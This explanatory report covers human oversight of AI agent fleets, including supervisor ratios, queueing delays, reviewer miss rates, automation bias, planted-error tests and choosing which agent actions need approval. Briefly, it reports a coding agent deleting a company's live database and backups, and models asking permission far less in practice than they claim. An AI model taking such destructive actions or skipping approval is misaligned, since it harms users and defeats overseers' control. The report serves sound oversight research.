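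In trial guidelines issued in December 2023, China's transport ministry allowed fully driverless taxis to use remote safety officers but set a legal minimum of one officer for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo's fleet would have needed 1,000 people on duty. The Chinese and Waymo figures cover different jobs, because a safety officer replaces someone who sits in the car and watches the road, while a Waymo assistant waits for a question. A regulator who copied either figure without requiring the same duties would get a very different level of oversight from the one intended.

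Any such ratio also goes out of date. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. According to Motional's letter, the share was about 6% in 2026, after its cars got better at changing lanes. Expansion can instead increase the need for supervision. Waymo served six cities in February 2026, and by August it was sending cars to 15, where they kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

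### Answering questions is the lighter duty

An assistant who answers agents' questions works only when an agent asks one, and by then the agent has already found the difficult moment. A reviewer has to look for the difficult moments, so the reviewer's work grows with everything the agents do. In the example, each agent finishes a task every 72 minutes, and a record takes six minutes to read.

| Duty | One agent needs attention | Time for each need | Fan-out | People on duty for 2,000 agents |
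|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | Every 4 hours | 5 minutes | 48 | 42 |
| Read every task record | Every 72 minutes | 6 minutes | 12 | 167 |
| Watch the agent work | Constantly | All of it | 1 | 2,000 |

Answering agents' questions is also less work because it leaves out the errors that agents do not notice. The refund agents that paid 300 customers twice did not notice the mistake, so they did not ask about it. If fan-out is calculated from the interval between questions, an agent that never asks has an infinite fan-out, and an agent that becomes worse at recognising its own mistakes appears to need less supervision. Olsen and Goodrich's definition avoids this problem because neglect time ends when performance drops below the acceptable level, whether or not the robot signals for help. A deployer who wants an accurate figure has to examine a sample of finished work to find out how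 long agents run before they go wrong, because the log of questions doesn't show this.

Remote assistants can also give wrong answers. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Fan-out measures whether a person has time to respond. Measuring how often people judge correctly requires separate tests.

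### Why waits grow so steeply

The formula gives the number of agents that would keep a supervisor busy every minute. It works as a staffing level only if each agent raises its question just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. Real questions arrive irregularly. A supervisor may have nothing to do from 9:00 to 9:20, then get four questions at 9:25, and cannot use the earlier idle time to answer them.

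Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows what this costs. If questions arrive at random and independently of one another, and the time to answer them varies in the standard random way, then with one supervisor

average wait = interaction time × load ÷ (1 − load),

where load is the share of the supervisor's time that the questions take up. The term 1 − load is the spare time available for working off a queue. At 80% load it is a fifth of the day, at 95% it is a twentieth, and at 100% a queue that forms by chance may never clear. For questions that take five minutes on average, the waits are as follows.

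| Load | Average wait, one supervisor | Average wait, five sharing one queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 7.6 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes | 1 hour 38 minutes |

Raising the load from 80% to 90% more than doubles the wait, which is why the example assumes that the five people answer questions for only 80% of their time. Supervisors also need breaks. May Mobility's letter describes a ten-minute rest for every 75 minutes worked.

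Sharing a queue shortens waits a great deal because a free supervisor can take requests that would otherwise wait for a busy one. At 80% load, an agent that must wait for its own supervisor waits seven times as long as one that can go to any of the five. But a supervisor with 400 agents of their own gets to know them and may answer faster. Waymo pools its assistants but matches each request to someone with the right certification, which leaves a smaller pool for unusual problems.

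Larger pools can run closer to full load. With 42 people, the bare minimum for the example fleet, the load is 99% and the average wait is about 14 minutes. Adding three people cuts the wait to less than a minute. A deployer should therefore staff above the minimum, which for a large team means adding relatively few people.

### When many agents need help at once

All these waits depend on agents asking independently. Copies of one agent often do not, because they share a design and rely on the same outside systems. Suppose the five people are coping well at 80% load when a supplier changes its invoice form and 200 agents get stuck in the same minute. Their questions need 1,000 minutes of attention. If the team answers in order of arrival, the last of the 200 waits three hours and 20 minutes. Meanwhile, other agents keep joining the queue at the usual rate. That leaves only one person's worth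 of capacity to shrink the queue, so it takes nearly 17 hours to clear.

One such burst a month would barely change the monthly averages. The load would rise from 80% to about 80.5%, and the wait to just under six minutes. A director who saw only those two numbers would have no reason to think anything had gone wrong.

Waymo met a burst of this kind on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm it was safe to proceed. The company had introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests came close together and a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added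 to the congestion. As the power cut went on and the city urged people to stay off the roads, Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

The total work was probably small. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had led to a request that took 30 seconds, the total would have been 58 hours of work, or less than an hour for each of 70 people. The actual number of requests and the staffing that day are not public, and the count leaves out cars that never got through. Still, averaged over the day, the team would have looked ample. The problem must have been the timing of the requests, the length of the difficult cases, a shortage of people certified to handle them, or some mixture of these.

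In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests another possible cause: a poor system for sorting, queuing and reassigning requests when demand exceeds capacity. He has seen such systems at companies in this industry, and thinks they can produce spiralling delays, worse than the shortage of staff alone would explain. He is speculating about Waymo, but he also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars before the rest could move. A queue that treats each car as a separate case cannot take that into account. Blocked cars may also send requests of their own, making the backlog longer.

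Software agents can have the same problem. If one agent stops halfway through updating a customer's account and keeps the file locked while it waits, any other agent that needs the file will stop too, and each may send its own question to the same supervisor.

Markey's office concentrates on a different delay, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. The companies that answered gave one-way averages of 100 to 300 milliseconds. That delay matters a lot to someone steering a car remotely. When a car has stopped and needs guidance, the wait for a free person can be hundreds of times longer, and none of the published figures covers that wait.

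### Planning for the worst hour

After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It did not announce a larger team. The change removes the cause of the burst, but it also removes a human check, which is safe only if the check was no longer needed. Zoox, according to its letter, tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are. When they are stretched, it calls in more people, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available.

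The team in the example has similar choices. To answer all 200 stuck agents within half an hour while keeping up with ordinary questions, it would need about 38 people at short notice. It would do better to use software that detects that the 200 questions are the same, so one five-minute answer can serve them all. The team should also be able to answer an urgent question about a large payment before 200 routine ones. If the agents can stop without holding anything up, a three-hour wait may lead to nothing worse than a late invoice, but an agent that has paused halfway through moving a patient's records may do harm within minutes.

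Whichever of these the team chooses, its ratio is still one supervisor to 400 agents. An outsider needs to know three things to judge that ratio: what work the agents do, whether the supervisor answers questions or checks conduct, and how long agents waited for an answer in the worst hour. The deployer can get the waiting time from its logs if they record when each agent asked and when somebody answered. If the deployer has never had a bad hour, it can simulate one by having 200 agents ask the same question at once and timing the replies.

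## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

Every staffing figure so far assumes that reviewers notice whatever is wrong with the task records they read, but they often don't. A reviewer's detection rate is the share of bad cases they catch, and their false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases they flag. If the five people in the example have a detection rate of 70%, their 300 daily reviews catch as many bad cases as 210 perfect reviews would, and the share of the fleet's work that they effectively check drops from 0.75% to about 0.53%.

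In a 2013 study, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known diagnoses into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening service. Radiologists there caught 70% of the cancers. In a separate session where half of the images showed cancer, radiologists caught 88% of the same cancers.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by asking volunteers to look for tools among other objects in mock X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people gave up sooner, typically in less time than it took to find a tool that was there.

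Reviewers may therefore get worse at catching errors as agents get better. At the miss rates in that experiment, if 10% of records contain an error, 1.6% of all records are bad ones that reviewers pass. If the agents improve until only 1% of records contain an error, that share falls to 0.3%. This is still a clear gain, but missed errors fall only to about a fifth of their earlier level when total errors fall to a tenth.

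Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people could tell targets from harmless items about equally well whether targets were rare or common. But when targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller than the average, because the largest shifts came from small studies, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished.

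A particular kind of error can also be rare even when reviewers see plenty of others. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of about 200 million searches in a phone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of the rarest ones. A reviewer who is good at spotting duplicate refunds may likewise approve the one refund that an agent sent to a stranger's account.

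Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), found that many misses were hasty responses, which people fixed if they could change their last answer. Allowing corrections is simple, but Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, point out that it has not worked in harder searches. Judging a task record is also hard, so it may not work there either. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) attributes the misses to wandering attention instead.

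Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures. Judging from a record whether an agent did the right thing is a different task, and the effect could be weaker or even reversed. Caruso and colleagues note that people who classify items one at a time and never learn whether they were right sometimes start to count more and more things as targets. An agent's reviewers rarely learn what they missed, so they might gradually start flagging trivial problems. A deployer can't settle this from the literature and has to test its own reviewers.

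### What automation does to the person checking it

Automation bias is a different problem, which arises because reviewers normally see the agent's answer before forming their own opinion. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

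*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also describes a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on and what it implies. The drone pilots in the FleetScape study had this problem with ten drones.

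In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty as an irony of automation. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle the cases it can't. But people kept up their skills and their feel for the system by doing that routine work, so the more capable the machine is, the less prepared they are when it fails.

Some of the best evidence of skill loss comes from Polish hospitals that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the result holds up, a few months of using AI made experienced doctors worse at finding growths without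 it.

### How developers check coding agents

There is still little direct evidence about people who oversee AI agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers rarely watched agents work. They put effort into instructions and planning beforehand and into review afterwards, and had found ways to shorten the review.

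Many reviewers judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They read test results instead of the code, or skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. When the work was outside their expertise, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

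With each shortcut, the reviewer reads something quicker than the work itself, often something the agent also produced. The agent helped draft the plan, wrote the summary and may have written the tests, so if it misunderstood the task, all three can contain the same mistake. One developer also ran two different agents on the same task and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

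Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and some are sensible. A test suite that a person has checked carefully can catch errors that a tired reader would miss. The developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of software that other teams would rely on. Careful review takes a lot of work partly because an agent asked to fix one thing may change several others, and the developer then has to reread everything.

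Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Nearly all had generous budgets and good tools, and they gave agents fairly small tasks. Reviewers with less expertise or longer records to read would probably rely more on shortcuts. But the study didn't measure how many errors the developers missed, so it can't show what share they caught or whether those who took the most shortcuts missed the most.

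### Does oversight wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from this kind of evidence: "Oversight degrades the overseer." As people hand over more work, they practise less and understand less of what they approve. The researchers suggest that this can also make the agents worse. Developers often train models on human approval, and a tired reviewer may approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. Training on those approvals would reward agents for work that looks fine at a glance but is harder to check properly.

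They answer several objections, including the view that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep in mind. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are fair reasons to think adaptation might be harder, but they don't show that it will fail. Much of their evidence on long-term harm is self-reported or comes from studies of other uses of AI, such as an experiment that recorded brain activity while people wrote essays.

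Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think better explanations and logs would solve the problem. But they note that an explanation can be wrong or can anchor the reader on the agent's view, and that no interface will relieve the fatigue of someone who has been approving requests all afternoon. Others expect well-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, but Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. That answer is sufficient for a deployer already running 2,000 agents.

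A deployer that measures its reviewers' detection rate every month will find out whether they are adapting or wearing down, so it doesn't have to take a side on the long-term question.

### Signing faster than anyone can read

Sometimes the number of documents alone shows that a reviewer can't have checked them properly. Around 2010, many American courts required mortgage companies seeking to foreclose on a home to submit a sworn statement from someone who knew the facts of the loan. A team leader at GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed up to 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute if he did nothing else all day. He also testified that he didn't know what a statement contained beyond the borrower's name and the figures. The press called this practice robo-signing.

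GMAC argued that the fault was technical and the facts in the statements were correct. That seems to have been true of most cases. When US banking regulators examined a sample of files from the largest mortgage companies in 2011, they found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. They also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up with a modified loan. Someone who had read the file could have caught these errors. In 2012 five mortgage companies, including GMAC's parent, agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion over robo-signing and other abuses.

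In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx, a computer system that the health insurer Cigna used to compare the treatment on a claim with the diagnosis. If the two did not match Cigna's list, the claim went to a company doctor to sign off on the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them, and a former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 took about ten seconds.

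In its public reply, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software, neither AI nor an algorithm, that covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and pays most claims automatically. Cigna said patients have already been treated by the time of the review, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. In the lawsuit that followed, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, according to *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing by both sides. Cigna said its doctors checked the procedure, the diagnosis code and the relevant policy before signing, and could work quickly because the policies already contained the medical evidence.

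The judge dismissed the patients' main claim, which was for unpaid benefits, but let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed. *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows the two sides still taking testimony in August 2026, with trial set for 30 November 2027. No court has yet decided whether the reviews were adequate.

Cigna's best argument is that the matching rule is usually right, but this would mean that the rule makes the decision and the doctor's signature adds very little. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records. If so, the doctors could not have caught any error that shows up only in those records, even with more time per claim. Complaints would not have revealed the problem either, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

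### Planting known errors

The deployer can test what reviewers catch by mixing cases with known errors into their normal work. Many countries require airports to do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots the threat learns at once that it was fake (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must retrain.

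For the refund agents, somebody outside the review team could take records that an expert has confirmed are correct and add one error to each, such as a second refund on the same order or a payment to the wrong customer. Real past errors are better, because agents make mistakes that people might not think to invent. The planted records go into the ordinary queue, marked only in a list that the reviewers can't see. Reviewers should know that tests take place and hear the result after each one. The deployer must also make sure that approving a planted record doesn't issue a refund.

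The queue should also include some records that the expert has confirmed are correct and left unchanged. Without them, the test could not distinguish a reviewer who catches every error from one who rejects everything.

Five planted errors a day would take half an hour of the team's 30 hours and provide about 100 results in a month of 20 working days. If the team catches 70 of them, its true detection rate is probably between 60% and 78%. Each person will have seen only about 20, so the range for someone who catches 14 is wider, from 48% to 85%. A month of tests is therefore enough to judge the team, but too short to rank its members.

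Deployers often look instead at the overrule rate, the share of cases where the reviewer rejects what the agent did. They already have this number, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose that 2% of the 300 records contain a real error and reviewers wrongly reject 1% of the sound ones. With a detection rate of 70%, they overrule about seven records a day. If the detection rate halves to 35%, they overrule about five. A manager would hardly notice the difference, or might think the agents had improved.

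Time per case is also more useful alongside the results on planted errors, because a fast reviewer who catches them is good at the job. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay the same, and whether reviewers spend longer on complicated cases. They warn that collecting this data is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people will work to improve any number the organisation uses to judge them. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can leave a record open while they do something else.

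The planted errors have to be varied and about as subtle as real ones. A team that gets only duplicate refunds will become good at finding them, but its score will be a poor measure of how well it catches other errors. A planted record also tests only how well reviewers read records. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a 95% miss rate for baggage screeners, from undercover tests in which people carried banned items through real checkpoints. The equivalent for a fleet of agents is to give one agent a task designed to go wrong and see whether anyone stops it.

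### Which remedies improve detection

Planting errors can also help reviewers catch more real ones, because they come to expect more errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students look for a letter T in 250 images, 10% of which contained one. When they mixed in another 50 images that all contained a T, the students found more of the real ones, with hardly any extra false alarms. In another experiment with two different targets, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one.

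Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result when they compared planted cases with the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram. They kept the total workload the same and used simple artificial images. In the version that looked more like tumours, planted cases led people to report more real targets but also more false alarms, so they were no better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their experiments were small and the readers were not radiologists, but the result fits the finding that rarity mainly affects how much evidence people need before they report a target.

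Every remedy uses some of the 30 hours a day that the five people have for review. In the table, a planted record takes six minutes to review, like any other, and writing down an independent judgement first doubles the time per record.

| Use of 30 hours | Real records reviewed | Detection rate | Equivalent perfect reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader per record | 300 | 70% | 210 |
| One planted error for every five real records | 250 | 84% needed to break even | 210 |
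| Two readers per record | 150 | 91% if their misses are unrelated | 137 |
| Independent judgement first | 150 | 100% at the very best | 150 |

If the aim is to find as many errors as possible across the fleet, assigning two readers to each record is a poor use of time. The 91% is also optimistic, since Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which two people tended to miss the same targets. But when a particular payment is large and irreversible, raising the chance of catching an error in it from 70% to even 80% may be well worth another six minutes.

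The same applies to having reviewers decide what the agent should have done before they see what it did. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar measures in 2021 on people choosing healthier meal ingredients with an AI's advice. The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a deployer that chooses the interface its reviewers prefer may end up with the least effective one.

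The evidence for shorter shifts is mixed. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, which is a good reason to limit turns at watching live activity. Reviewing records is less monotonous, because each one requires a decision. In 2016 Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published a trial covering nearly 1.2 million women in English breast screening, where two people read each batch of mammograms. For half of the batches, the second reader went through in reverse order, so that the two would not be tired at the same point. Changing the order made no difference to how many cancers they found. The batches were short, however, so the trial is weak evidence about the sixth hour of a day spent reading refund records. The five people could test for fatigue by comparing the share of planted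 errors they catch at each hour of the day.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI. Nobody seems to have tested either practice with people who oversee agents, although the colonoscopy result makes working without AI look sensible. If each of the five spent half a day a week handling refunds by hand, the team would review an average of 270 records a day, and its detection rate would have to rise from 70% to 78% to catch as many errors as before. Even without that gain, the practice could be worthwhile if the team ever has to take over from the agents.

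None of this will help much if the organisation rewards speed. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared. Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that the scorecard also counted their errors.

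## Choosing which actions a person must see

The five people in the example can review 300 cases a day. If they divided their 30 hours equally among all 40,000 tasks, each task would get 2.7 seconds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that reviewing everything equally looks thorough but leaves less scrutiny for each case, and that people should review where they can change the outcome. A deployer who accepts this has to decide when an agent must stop and wait for a person's review.

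### Approving every action

An agent can wait for a person's approval before every action. This suits a new design whose failings are still unknown, or a short task with a lot at stake, because someone sees each action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users to approve its commands this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began moving individual and team plans to an automated check.

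Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons for that change. Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, which proves little by itself, since most of the commands were probably safe. The stronger evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee would, and Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative. But even if the overall refusal rate were three times as high, people would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

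People also avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so even if a deployer requires approval for every command, some of its staff may run commands without reviewing them.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 cases and then gets steadily worse. When this reviewer checked all 125 actions in a deliberately difficult set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When software allowed the 36% of actions it rated least risky and sent the reviewer the rest, the share fell to 42%. The simulation shows how reviewing fewer actions could prevent more harm, but because the reviewer's decline is an assumption, deployers can't use it to work out how many actions their own reviewers can handle.

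### Approving only listed kinds of action

A deployer can list in advance which kinds of action are forbidden, which may go ahead and which must wait for a person to review them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software applies the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and sends everything else to a person, including actions nobody anticipated.

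Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar list, which determines which of the agent's actions go through an automated check. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because a user can restore earlier versions. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the check, which has more than twenty rules against actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage. An AI model does the checking, but a deployer could use the same list to choose which actions a person reviews.

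Lists tend to become too permissive as people add exceptions. By June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands, and many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Anthropic's automated check ignores such rules where it recognises them, but the company concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

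A list can also send people far too many cases. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a filter that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. If the example fleet sent even 10% of its tasks to people, those people would have 4,000 cases a day, or 400 hours of work.

### Letting the agent ask

An agent can also decide when to stop and ask a person. This takes no one's time while the work is straightforward, and the agent may notice something unusual that no list anticipated. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped more often than people interrupted it. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. The most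 common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches.

An agent's answers about when it would ask the user are a poor guide to when it does. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 48 scenarios in two forms. In one, the model judged a proposed action, and in the other it did the task with simulated tools. All ten models chose to ask less often when doing the task. One chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of its tasks. The cause is unclear because the two forms differed in several ways. For example, the tasks never mentioned permission.

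Three of the models also took a test with explicit written rules about when to ask, and scored between 97.3% and 100%. A deployer should therefore write down which actions the agent must ask about and leave only the rest to its judgement. The deployer should also set the payment system to block large payments that lack approval, in case the agent doesn't ask.

The supervisor also has to read the question, because clicking "approve" on everything will leave some agents stuck. In Pochampally's follow-up, the agent acted after a plain "yes" to 97.5% of simple permission questions, but to only a third of questions about timing.

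### Watching and interrupting

In the fourth approach, a person lets agents act and steps in when something looks wrong. Claude Code users move towards this approach as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does before it stops or the user steps in.

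Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to monitoring the work, and advises policymakers not to require approval of every action. The experiment with dangerous commands supports that advice, but the interruption figures are weaker evidence for it. Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the data don't show how many harmful actions people missed. Nearly all the data also come from software development, where users can test the result.

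These users were mostly following their own work. A supervisor with 400 agents cannot follow each of them, and some harm happens too fast for even a dedicated observer to stop. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single call to the company's cloud provider also removed the backups and caused a 30-hour outage. The provider's system deleted the data without asking for confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

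### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing an action beforehand is worthwhile if

chance of harm × loss × detection rate > cost of review and delay.

A review is worth doing when the loss it avoids on average is greater than its cost. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, reviewers catch 70% of harmful actions, and a review costs $10, including the cost of the delay. A review is then worth doing if the harm would cause a loss of more than about $14,300. It avoids $35 on average when the potential loss is $50,000, but only $3.50 when it is $5,000.

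The result depends heavily on the reviewers' detection rate. At the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, reviewing the $50,000 action avoids only $6.80 of expected loss, less than the review costs. A deployer whose reviewers perform at that level should improve their detection rate before sending them more cases.

Factories have long used a version of this rule, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming popularised. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of a later failure. Otherwise it should not inspect routinely. One television maker spent 30 cents testing each circuit, although only 15 in 100,000 were faulty and a failure cost $30 to repair. Each test saved less than half a cent on average, so the testing wasted $17.76 per television.

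Deming assumed that later failures reveal every bad part. Later failures often don't reveal an agent's bad actions, which is one reason to estimate the detection rate separately. Papadakis pointed out in a 1985 analysis that Deming's rule also assumes a stable process. An agent's error rate can change overnight when its developer updates the model, so the deployer has to keep checking a sample of the actions it has otherwise decided not to review.

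Deming's rule also treats errors as independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for errors that spread because agents build on one another's unreviewed work. In its example, an agent's expected harm per action is a third of the cost of review. Under the rule, people would review none of the agent's actions, but when errors spread, the lowest-cost policy is to review about a fifth of them.

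The cost of a review also doesn't stay fixed at $10. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) counts the delay that each review imposes on everything behind it in the queue. Reviewers who sensibly account for this delay let riskier work pass unchecked as the queue grows. In one example, a riskier mix of work raises the threshold for review from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so checking becomes less strict when there are more errors to catch. The refund team could guard against this by fixing the threshold for its most harmful actions and making agents wait for review, however long the queue is.

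### Ranking cases when time runs out

To apply the rule to a whole fleet, the deployer needs to know how many actions could do lasting harm. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, and classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If 0.8% of the 40,000 tasks in the example included an irreversible step, a person would need to review 320 cases a day. The team can handle only 300, so the queue would grow by 20 a day even if the team did nothing else.

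The real number could be much higher, because the 0.8% is a share of actions and a task contains many actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, with around ten actions each. If tasks in the example also took 40 actions, and irreversible actions were spread among them at random, more than a quarter of the tasks would contain at least one, and the team would have about 11,000 cases a day. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower the count. But for agents whose job is to pay refunds, nearly every task might include one.

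The 0.8% is also uncertain. Claude classified the calls, privacy rules prevented people from checking the underlying data, and some of the calls may have been tests. All the calls came from one company's customers, and about half involved software development. The share may since have grown. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) found that tools that let agents change things, rather than only read or reason, rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

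Too many actions are irreversible for irreversibility to be the only test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats it as the most important of five properties. The other four are the severity of harm, the time available for a decision, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence what the agent sees. In the decision rule, reversibility reduces the loss because a later review can still prevent harm. For example, if an agent moves a file to a folder where it stays recoverable for 30 days, a reviewer who looks tomorrow can prevent nearly as much harm as one who looks today.

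When more cases meet the rule than people have time to review, the team should rank them by expected loss avoided per minute of review. The figures below are invented and assume a 70% detection rate.

| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Loss avoided by review | Minutes | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a new supplier | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $35 | 6 | $5.83 |
| Sign a supplier contract | 1 in 1,000 | $120,000 | $84 | 30 | $2.80 |
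| Issue a large refund | 1 in 50 | $300 | $4.20 | 2 | $2.10 |
| Email a customer | 1 in 100 | $50 | $0.35 | 1 | $0.35 |

Reviewing a contract avoids more loss than any other single review, but a reviewer could check five supplier payments in the same half hour and avoid more than twice as much. At $10 for six minutes, review time costs $1.67 a minute, so the first three kinds of action are worth reviewing and the emails aren't. If the team is so busy with payments that it has to let contracts through unreviewed, another hour spent reviewing contracts would avoid $168 of loss for $100. The director then has a financial case for hiring someone or running fewer agents.

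Some actions are too dangerous to leave to agents, even with review. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that review cannot substitute for prevention against irreversible harm. A reviewer who catches 70% of harmful actions misses 30%, so a payment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5 million has an expected loss of $1,500 after review. The deployer should not let agents make that payment unless it brings in more than $1,500.

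### Harm from many small actions

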